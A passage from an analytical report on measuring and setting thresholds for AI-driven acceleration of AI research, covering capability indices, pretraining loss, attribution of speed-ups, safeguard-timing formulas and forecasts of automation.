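A researcher might give an AI agent a task that would take eight hours by hand, spend an hour checking the result, and do the task personally if the agent has failed. At a 50% success rate, this takes the researcher five hours on average (1 + ½ × 8), a speed-up of 1.6 times. At 80%, it takes 2.6 hours, a speed-up of about 3 times. If checking takes four hours, the 50% agent saves no time at all. The horizon is the same in both 50% cases, but the speed-up differs because it depends on how easy it is to recognise a good answer.

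The next unknown is how much of the laboratory's work can be delegated. In the earlier worked example, AI speeds up 60% of a laboratory's work, and overall progress goes about 1.2 times as fast. Suppose a second laboratory with the same model has reorganised itself around AI, and the model makes 95% of its work 20 times faster. Its productivity rises about tenfold and, under the same assumptions, its overall progress goes about 1.8 times as fast.

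Even that range depends on the exponent. Cotra assumes that researchers and computing power for experiments matter about equally, which makes algorithmic progress rise as the square root of productivity. The second laboratory's factor then becomes 2.1, just past Anthropic's threshold of 2. Cotra also argues that the productivity needed to double the pace grows over time, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Researchers would at first have to be four to nine times as productive, and Cotra guesses about ten times after several months of faster progress. A two-month horizon could therefore be enough to double the pace in one year but not to sustain it in the next.

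A halt set at a two-month horizon could also come too late. On the curve from the worked example, a model with a 50% horizon of two months has an 80% horizon of about two working weeks. A laboratory that had learned to divide its projects into two-week pieces might get most of the benefit well before the 50% horizon reached two months, so the speed-up would already have begun when the halt took effect.

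Time horizons are still useful as leading indicators, because evaluators can measure them before a company has reorganised its research around a model. To convert one into an acceleration factor, the company would also have to record how its researchers divide their time among tasks of different lengths, how many of those tasks they delegate, and how long they spend checking the results. OpenAI now publishes some figures of this kind, but it warned in September that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as these figures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

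## Can the speed-up be read from the record of AI progress?

An evaluator can measure the pace of progress directly instead of estimating it from task lengths. The usual method is to plot a measure of capability against each model's date, fit a straight line, and check whether newer models follow a steeper one. If scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 20, progress is twice as fast. This compares the present with the past, so it doesn't show how fast a company would be progressing without AI.

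### How an index combines many benchmarks

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough for this, because the best models soon get nearly every question right. A capability index links many benchmarks through item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index of mathematics questions, scaled to match Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

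1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 0.2. A model with an ability of 150 then has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 140, 50% at 150 and 12% at 160. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models took both tests.

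Epoch AI's choice to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 is arbitrary, but other choices would multiply the old and new slopes by the same factor. The formula matters more, because it defines a point by its effect on the odds of a right answer. In the example, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.22. Nobody has shown that each point adds the same amount of danger or takes the same amount of research, so a slope that doubles on this scale might not double on another reasonable one.

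Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks to public ones. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, but Anthropic can include models it hasn't released.

### The slope had already doubled once

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Companies train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded for success. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since that release, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training.

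Epoch AI tested whether the change was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data on four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted the next six months. Progress had clearly accelerated on ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index, where separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not trained models for those conditions.

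The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check. A threshold for "overall AI capabilities", the phrase used in Anthropic's policy, needs a broader measure.

The 2024 break also shows that a doubled slope isn't enough evidence that AI is speeding up research. The slope roughly doubled after people found a better way to train models, and AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have done much of the work.

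The trend still looked steady in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, within a point of a line rising 14 points a year from GPT-5's score. Epoch AI then reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, against 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record about a week later. A score of 174 is about six points above the line, or more than five months ahead of it. The gain since June is equivalent to about 28 points a year, but each score is uncertain by about three points either way, so the slope between two models is only weak evidence of a speed-up.

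### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced the same difficulty in April 2026, when it had to interpret the performance of one very strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's own index, the model scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

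Anthropic also fitted lines with a bend in them, and the result depended heavily on where the bend went:

| Where the line bends | Slope before, points a year | Slope after, points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

An acceleration threshold of 2 lies between these ratios. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, because Anthropic announced it only two months after Opus 4.6.

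An outside analysis that spring accepted the higher ratio. At 4.28 times the old pace, Anthropic appeared to have made about 8.6 months of progress in two months. The same analysis estimated from the chart that the score had risen by about eight points, which would have taken about six months at the old pace. The model was remarkable by either figure, but neither is a reliable estimate of a new rate of progress.

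Anthropic attributed the gain to human research and gave no details. That explanation may well be right, but it was convenient for the company, since under its policy a doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for much of it. Outsiders proposed that the gain came from a larger training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that the model was about five times as large. A jump in size would bring future progress forward once, and the company couldn't keep increasing size at that rate.

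Later scores at first supported the idea of a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored only one point above the old line. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.7 probably came too soon to benefit from Mythos Preview's help. Mythos 5 then scored on the long-run line too, but the strength of that evidence depends on which models are used to fit the line. Including a high recent score makes the line steeper, so the next high score looks ordinary.

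By November the data favoured a lasting change. METR, which had access to Anthropic's unreleased models, used a full year of them to estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled since October 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the model raises the ratio to 1.69. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. If so, METR is right about the present pace, but a company that looked at the whole year would have found a speed-up below a threshold of 2.

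An index may also hide acceleration. Benchmark builders try to make new benchmarks hard for the latest models, and developers then train models to do well on them. dprkay suggests that this cycle could bias the scores towards straight lines.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A developer first trains a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then teaches it to reason and follow instructions. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text that it has not seen. In the usual units, a model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. A lower loss means better prediction, and researchers don't need a new benchmark as models improve.

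Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) published OpenAI's losses and argued that developers should adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined lines and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

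A factor of 7 would far exceed every published threshold, but it depends on an unusually flat baseline. Loss fell about as much in the few months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the fitted line falls over the whole period up to February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. If the gains since February had arrived evenly from GPT-4 onwards, loss would have fallen by about 0.03 a year throughout, with no visible break.

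gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation for this pattern that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and use computing power that it had been unable to use well before. gw considers this the explanation that any other has to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. Pachocki's own forecast fits it too. He writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one AI has brought to mathematics, could come as soon as 2027, which suggests that it had not arrived when the line bent.

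The break could also be partly an artefact. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The sample of unseen code is also small. Neither problem obviously explains a sharp fall that began in 2026, long after the change in how text is divided.

The same company's progress shows no such break on other measures. METR proposed a reason on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. ECI and METR's own index reflect this gain, but pretraining loss does not, so the measures can diverge. METR presents this as a hypothesis that it has reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

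Models with the same loss can differ widely in capability. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Anyone tracking only pretraining loss would have missed the break of 2024. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among open-weight models with equal loss, ECI still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

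No framework defines its threshold by loss, which is narrower than the overall progress the frameworks refer to. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

A company could bring its loss figures closer to Anthropic's wording by converting them into effective compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute lowered loss by 0.05, an invented figure. The old slope would then mean that effective compute grew about 2.8-fold a year, and the new slope more than 1,300-fold. OpenAI would have to publish its real conversion curve before anyone could do this calculation, and the result would still cover only pretraining.

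### What else could have steepened the line?

Even when a company's progress really has doubled, attribution remains, and it is the hardest part of applying the threshold.

Mowshowitz reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power, a strong alternative explanation, was not the cause, but other explanations remain. Of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, two named hiring as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest. One favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

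*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of posts, makes a good case that the speed-up came from human ideas. When the ECI trend is split by company, the 2024 speed-up appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and the overall pace is not four times what it was before 2024. Anthropic may have begun large-scale reasoning training later, which would explain the record without any help from AI agents. But a similar factor doesn't prove a similar cause, and Anthropic's speed-up also came when its agents were becoming much more useful.

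Comparing more companies could help settle this. If a training method caused the break, each company should speed up when it adopts the method. If AI agents caused it, companies with equally good agents should speed up at about the same time, whatever training methods they already had. Public scores allow a rough version of this test, but companies don't publish when they adopted a method or how good their internal agents were.

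Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the cause of the doubling matters less for some conclusions than it seems. If AI labour did produce the doubling, extra labour can speed up research a lot before a shortage of computing power limits it. If it didn't, research effort must be producing more progress than people expected, perhaps because reinforcement learning opened up many easy gains. In either case, one link in the feedback loop from better AI to faster research is stronger than it looked. But applying Anthropic's threshold still requires knowing which link it is.

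### Dividing up a speed-up

The method economists use to explain a country's growth also works for a laboratory. They measure inputs such as workers and machines, estimate how much growth each one accounts for, and treat the rest as better technology.

Suppose algorithmic progress has tripled, which is what doubling overall progress requires if algorithms supply half of it. Beyond their usual growth, the company's research staff have doubled and its computing power for experiments has tripled. Progress rises with each of these to the power 0.4, the exponent from the earlier worked example:

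| Cause | Growth beyond the usual | Effect on algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 2 times | 1.32 times |
| Computing power for experiments | 3 times | 1.55 times |
| Everything else | Not measured | 1.47 times |
| All causes together | | 3 times |

On a logarithmic scale, "everything else" accounts for about a third of the speed-up. If AI caused all of that third, it would have made researchers about 2.6 times as productive. With exponents of 0.3 instead of 0.4, the share rises to about half. The company and its critics could therefore agree on every measured input and still disagree about whether AI accounts for "much" of the doubling.

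The remainder also includes human ideas, errors in the other estimates, and luck. Separating AI help from these requires records of how the work was done, and Chan and colleagues propose several that a company could keep:

| Record | If AI help is the main cause | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | Moves from writing code and running experiments to choosing projects and checking results | Changes little |
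| Distribution of computing power | More goes to running AI agents inside the company | More goes to experiments and training runs |
| Computing as a share of research spending | Rises as the company pays for agents instead of new staff | Rises because experiments get bigger, or falls because of hiring |
| Number of researchers | Stays level or falls while progress speeds up | Grows faster than before |

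None of these is enough alone. Computing power takes a larger share of spending when agents replace staff, but also when a company buys more chips for experiments. The case that AI is helping becomes much stronger if most of the extra spending goes to running agents, the number of researchers is level, and people spend most of their day checking AI's work. Even then, this evidence wouldn't show how large the effect on progress is.

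Chan and colleagues consider staff numbers, spending and the distribution of computing power fairly easy to track, but recording how researchers spend their time would take special software and raise privacy concerns. They suggest that companies report their spending and use of computing power to governments in confidence, possibly combined into industry-wide totals, and that outsiders estimate staff numbers from public sources. Such totals would protect secrets but be of little use for deciding whether a threshold has been crossed, because a threshold applies to one company at a time.

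OpenAI has already published figures on its researchers' spending on AI agents. dprkay infers from them that spending by the heaviest users doubled in the five weeks to mid-August 2026. Spending can't keep doubling every five weeks for long, so if rising spending is driving the speed-up, the speed-up should slow unless agents become cheaper or better.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking each year's gain in algorithmic efficiency. This would separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to bigger computers, though not always cleanly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements hardly help small models but help large ones a lot. In an invented example, a technique saves 10% of the computing power in a small training run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Even if researchers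 found the technique years ago, most of its benefit appears only when the company can afford the large run, and an evaluator might then mistake the gain for the result of a new discovery made with AI.

A stronger test is to measure the effects of different improvements separately. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this for public methods. They took one training recipe and one dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared the scores. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. A company could sort its own recent improvements into those found mainly by AI and those found mainly by people, then retrain a small model without each group. The sorting would be difficult, since a researcher may have an idea that an agent tests and corrects.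 The test would also miss dead ends that AI helped people avoid. But unlike staff surveys and spending records, it would measure how AI's contributions affect the models themselves.

### The right quantity, but late

For a threshold defined by the pace of progress, a capability trend has a large advantage over uplift trials and time horizons. It already reflects the effects of slow reviewers, shortages of computing power, duplicated research and everything else that weakens the link between faster tasks and better models. Evaluators can therefore tell whether the pace has doubled without guessing the exponents, which matter only for working out what caused the change.

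However, a trend is a lagging indicator. Suppose researchers start using a much better agent in January. They need time to learn to use it, and their improvements must then go into a training run. dprkay guesses that improvements to pretraining take three to six months to show up. If a stronger model appears in July, it is a single point above the line, as Mythos Preview was, and the company may need another model or two to tell a new slope from a one-time jump. By then it might be the following January, and the company would have spent a year using the agent to build its successors. Using unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic, removes only the wait between training and release.

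A developer can measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a sudden fall could warn the company months before the finished model gets an index score. But pretraining loss covers only one stage of training. If companies came to treat it as a limit, they would have a reason to seek their gains in reinforcement learning, where pretraining loss doesn't measure them.

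## How much speed-up is too much?

A company could measure its progress, be confident that the pace has doubled, and still not know whether that is too much. The answer depends on which harms are coming and how long people need to prepare for them, so the threshold has to be based on those harms.

### Working back from the harm

Take one dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. At the baseline pace, a model will have it in T months. Safeguards against it take R months to build, and the company starts building them only after it has confirmed that progress has sped up, which takes d months. If progress is m times as fast as the baseline, the capability arrives after T/m months, while the safeguards are ready after R + d. The safeguards are ready in time only if m is no higher than

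T / (R + d)

If the capability is 36 months away and the safeguards take 12, the highest tolerable factor is 3 when the company can confirm the speed-up at once, and 2 when confirmation takes six months. Other values give very different limits:

| Time to build safeguards | Confirmed at once | Confirmed after 3 months | Confirmed after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 12 months | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
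| 24 months | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The 36 months and 12 months are round numbers for illustration, because nobody has measured either. But in the formula, a month spent on confirmation counts as much as a month spent on building. A threshold of 5 would be low enough only if confirmation and building together took no more than about seven months.

The biggest assumption is that the factor is constant from the start. A speed-up that is still growing needs a much lower threshold than a steady one. Suppose the pace begins at the baseline and doubles every year. The capability then arrives after 19.5 months. The pace reaches twice the baseline after 12 months, so even if the company notices the same day, it has only 7.5 months to do a year's work. To be ready in time, it would need a threshold of about 1.5 times the baseline, or about 1.1 times if confirmation took six months.

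The limit also assumes that AI doesn't speed up work on safeguards, which makes it too strict if AI does. If AI speeds up half of that work by the same factor as everything else, the tolerable factor rises from 3 to 5 with instant confirmation, and from 2 to 2.5 with a six-month delay. How much AI can help with safeguards depends on the danger, so the same acceleration factor could be tolerable for one danger and far too high for another. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think that attack and defence could keep pace in hacking, where both are mostly digital. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

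For loss of control, R is largely the time that safety research needs, and nobody knows how productive that research is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. Its scenario uses forecasters' judgements, not measurements. In it, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Even if all the company's computing power goes into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, which makes R at least 17.2 months. At that minimum, the tolerable speed-up factor for a danger 36 months away is 2.1, or about 1.6 if confirmation takes six months. If safety research were half as productive, R would be 34 months and almost any speed-up would be too much.

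T is also uncertain, and it must be estimated at the baseline pace. A forecast of when a danger will arrive may already include the effect of AI speeding up research, in which case dividing it by m would count the speed-up twice.

### The case for 2, 3 or 5

The published thresholds don't come from a calculation like this. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc, "with limited justification".

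Davidson, who works at Forethought, gives more reasons than most for treating tripled software progress as dangerous. An AI that tripled progress would probably have to automate more than three quarters of AI research tasks. A laboratory would make a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year, starting from an already extremely capable model and without more computing power for training. Progress might also become much faster soon afterwards. These reasons are good, but they would support a factor of 2.5 or 4 about as well. Only an estimate of the time needed for safeguards could narrow the range.

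Davidson's additional warning sign is software progress becoming twice as fast, at which point a laboratory should pause unless it already has strong protective measures. If algorithms supply half of AI progress, doubling the speed of software progress makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, so the warning sign comes well before Anthropic's threshold, which requires overall progress to double.

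However, confirming a speed-up could take a long time. Davidson's test is whether the laboratory has made three years of software progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. The long window guards against a lucky streak. But at 1.5 times the baseline pace, a capability 36 months away arrives in 24, so an 18-month test leaves only six months to prepare. If AI is very likely to be the cause, Davidson would accept one year of progress in six months, which leaves 18 months. Good records of what caused the speed-up could give the laboratory an extra year to prepare.

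Davidson also proposes a test for a speed-up that arrives too suddenly to show up in a trend. The laboratory gives each new model, say, ten AI research tasks. If the model can't do five of them alone, it is very unlikely to triple the pace.

The right number also depends on what the company does at the threshold. The formula assumes that it continues to develop AI while it builds safeguards. If it halts instead, the capability stops getting closer, so the company only needs to confirm the speed-up before the capability arrives. The limit is then T/d, which is 6 instead of 2 if confirmation takes six months. OpenAI's threshold comes with a halt, so its factor of 5 is less reckless than it looks beside Anthropic's 2. But a halt protects people only if it lasts until the safeguards are ready and no competitor develops the capability in the meantime.

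### Does OpenAI's lagging indicator come too late?

OpenAI's lagging indicator for the Critical level is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained "for several months". The critic who proposed a halt at a two-month time horizon objects that this lets far too much progress pass. Six months at that speed equals 30 months at the 2024 pace. If the dangerous capability was 36 months away at the start, it would now be six months away at the 2024 pace and about five weeks away at the faster one.

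Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the pace jumps straight to 5 and stays there. If the pace doubled every six months on the way up, the company would have made almost three years' worth of ordinary progress before it reached 5. After six more months at 5, the total would be more than five years' worth.

"Several months" could also mean three. If it does, Anterola and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's threshold allows the same extra progress as a year at Anthropic's doubled rate, since both put a company 12 months ahead of the baseline when OpenAI's rate is five times the normal pace. But Anthropic's policy doesn't require the doubling to last a year, and the two cases leave different amounts of warning. If a capability was 36 months away at the normal pace and the faster pace continued, it would be about four months away after three months at five times the pace,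 and six months away after a year at twice the pace.

Anterola and colleagues propose progress at five times the trend for three months as a minimum that every company could accept. When they applied this test to Claude Mythos Preview, they found that Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on the company's capability index in 134 days, 2.7 times the earlier rate. This is above Anthropic's factor of 2 but well below 5, so the result depends on which factor is used. They also point out that the test measures past progress. Researchers achieved the gain before the new model was available to help them, so the next gain could come faster.

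The best defence of OpenAI is that the lagging indicator is only a backstop. A model also reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, which OpenAI can test for before progress speeds up. A fivefold speed-up probably takes something close to such an agent, so this leading indicator should usually be met first. OpenAI also expects to have made significant progress on the protection that Critical requires by the time a model reaches the earlier High level. If nine months of a twelve-month job were done when the speed-up began, the tolerable factor with three months for confirmation would be 6, so a threshold of 5 would be low enough.

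This defence depends on OpenAI using the time well. The only measure it lists specifically for High is stronger security, so it could reach Critical with most of the other work still to do. The critic also argues that a model that already outperforms the best human researchers comes too late to serve as a warning, and OpenAI has published no test for such a model. A company might also reach a fivefold speed-up by running huge numbers of merely competent agents, and then only the lagging indicator would apply.

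### How people forecast the speed-up

To use the formula, a company needs to know how fast AI will progress over the next few years, which past measurements cannot show. Some forecasters build growth models in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Others project a trend forward to estimate when it will reach a milestone, or ask people with relevant knowledge or a good forecasting record.

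Chan and colleagues use a growth model of what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. In the model, progress speeds up if r, the *returns to research effort*, is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When r is above 1, each improvement in software adds enough automated research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Chan and colleagues take their figures from a study of three areas of AI research, in which the central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

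With the average of those estimates, each doubling of software efficiency makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and software progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. On the same assumptions, and if algorithms supply half of overall progress, the overall pace would reach twice today's about 13 months after full automation and five times today's about four months later. A company that took six months to confirm that it had reached Anthropic's factor of two would pass OpenAI's factor of five before it finished.

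This forecast is uncertain. The 90% intervals for r extend below 1 in two of the three areas, so the speed-up might fade instead. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains counted as software progress may have come from bigger computers. The calculation also leaves out shortages of data and computing power. But the forecast could be too low, because it starts from today's pace and so omits any jump at the moment of full automation. That jump could be large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers.

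Full automation hasn't happened yet, and Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the feedback from AI to research still isn't strong enough to keep progress speeding up by itself.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) instead starts its forecast from the present. Its eight inputs include the share of AI research that AI could already do in January 2026 (25–50%), the yearly gain in software efficiency (fivefold) and how quickly further gains become harder to find. The median forecast is that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. In most runs of the model, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035.

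The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest model, from summer 2026, uses only three numbers. One of its forecasters estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to a speed-up factor of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months. That would put the milestone around spring 2028. If the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff surveys might suggest, reaching the milestone would take about 15 months.

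For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events in many fields. It asked them whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR treats the results as only suggestive because there were so few participants and some of them disagreed by several orders of magnitude.

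### Why the forecasts differ

These forecasts are hard to compare because automating research is different from accelerating it. In most runs of METR's model, software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035. That averages about a twofold to sixfold improvement a year over nine years, compared with a starting rate of fivefold. So AI could do 99% of the research while software progress was, on average, hardly faster than in 2026, or even slower. A company in that position might never reach an acceleration threshold of 2.

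Chan and colleagues reach such a different result mainly because they assume that AI can do all the research. In METR's model, people always do a few of the tasks, AI can't make up for delays in those tasks, and improvements become harder to find. METR also assumes that computing power grows more slowly after 2029. It chose some of these assumptions to be conservative, and it leaves out the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing experiments. The main question is whether the last few per cent of the work can delay everything else. Evidence about which tasks people still do at AI companies would help answer it more than another estimate of how quickly AI writes code.

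Forecasts can also depend on small technical choices. METR found that an earlier version of the AI Futures Project's model could forecast full automation of coding anywhere from 2028 to 2049, depending on whether each doubling of the time horizon was assumed to take less improvement than the one before. The group now gives most weight to coding speed, partly because people disagree so much about that assumption.

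The survey's superforecasters and experts also disagreed about how likely extreme harm was. The superforecasters' median estimates for four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, were all below 0.5%, while the experts' were all above 18%. A gap remained when they were asked to assume a threefold speed-up. Two people could therefore agree on the size of a speed-up and still disagree about whether it was too large.

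### Have past forecasts held up?

Forecasters have done fairly well at predicting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies one clear failure, on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend, and others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would attract scrutiny. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day, forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap to the best human score during 2025. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that AI had already beaten the median human expert by May.

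Forecasts about AI's practical effects have a worse record. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* notes that expert forecasters were among those surprised when METR's 2025 trial found that AI slowed developers down. The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, and estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as the scenario, which is impressive for such a detailed forecast. But AI's effect on research speed, which an acceleration threshold depends on, is much further behind schedule than most of the other measures. The group attributes this partly to having overestimated the effect at the start.

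The group has also revised its forecasts substantially in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. Three months later, according to *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), one forecaster's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but a threshold based on that forecast would move too. If T fell from 36 months to 18, the tolerable factor in the original example would fall from 3 to 1.5.

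Nobody has yet shown that they can predict the speed-up itself. METR would like to test its model on earlier years but says this probably isn't feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

### Can a forecast cross a threshold?

Anthropic's threshold can be met before the speed-up happens, because it applies if the company observes or "expects" a doubling. OpenAI's lagging indicator and Google's acceleration level both require the speed-up to have happened.

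The formula gives a strong reason to allow this. If a company starts work on safeguards six months before the speed-up begins, d becomes −6 and the tolerable factor in the example rises to 6. Waiting six months for confirmation would reduce it to 2. An accurate forecast is therefore very valuable, and even a rough one could be useful if the alternative is to wait for a trend that may become clear too late.

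But the result then depends on how likely the speed-up must be and on who makes the forecast. Suppose a company had to act whenever the chance of a threefold speed-up before 2029 was at least 10%. The forecasts of the experts in METR's survey would have triggered the rule, but those of the superforecasters would not have. If the company makes the forecast, it has an incentive to choose a convenient one, and outsiders would struggle to prove it unreasonable.

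Forecasts of what a company will announce are even less suitable. In October 2026, FutureSearch (2026) estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report reaching one of its AI-research thresholds before the end of 2027. That estimate depends partly on how Google interprets the wording of its thresholds, so it is a poor guide to how fast AI will progress.

It seems better to use forecasts to choose an observation that will trigger action. METR's survey suggests a promising one. When the forecasters were told to assume that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups' estimates almost converged, at 20.5% and 18%. Better scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have been little evidence to them, because many expected those anyway. A company could commit in advance to act when a model first succeeds at the month-long projects. It would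 still be acting on a forecast, with roughly a one-in-five chance of the speed-up, but outsiders could check whether a model had succeeded.

IFP suggests that, for a similar reason, concrete thresholds could help people compromise. Those who expect a large speed-up get a rule that applies if they are right, and those who don't give up little by agreeing. Both sides would still need better data to choose which observation should trigger the rule. To estimate r, for example, Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents.

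## Are the same harms being counted twice?

A sceptic could say that a threshold for speeding up research adds nothing, because the harms it covers, such as biological, cyber and misalignment risks, already have their own thresholds. Suppose faster research leads to a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The company would test that model, find that it crosses the biology threshold, and add safeguards before release, just as it would have done a few years later at the normal pace.

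The reply is that tests and safeguards take calendar time, and a speed-up leaves less time for them. Which side is right depends on whether the other thresholds can adjust to a faster pace.

### When the other thresholds are enough

Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each dangerous level, to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment. Suppose a model becomes dangerous in biology at a score of 100, and scores rise by 10 points between assessments. An alert at 90 is early enough. If the pace of progress doubles but the assessment dates stay the same, a model can score 89 without setting off the alert, and the model tested at the next assessment can score 109. Under Google's framework, the company may test more often or move the alert if the pace of progress makes the safety margin too small. Moving the alert to 80 would make the biology threshold work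 again.

The sceptic is right about this case. The biology evaluators need to know the pace of progress, so someone has to measure it, but the measurement doesn't need its own threshold.

Moving the alert stops working when safeguards take a long time to build. If they take four assessment intervals, the alert must be set at 60 at the normal pace of progress and at 20 when that pace doubles. If today's models already score 65, the company had just enough warning before the speed-up but is now far too late to have the safeguards ready by 100. It can still halt at 100 until they are ready, and if it is certain to do so, the sceptic is right again. But Anthropic, for one, commits to delaying development in only two situations, and one company's halt doesn't stop its competitors.

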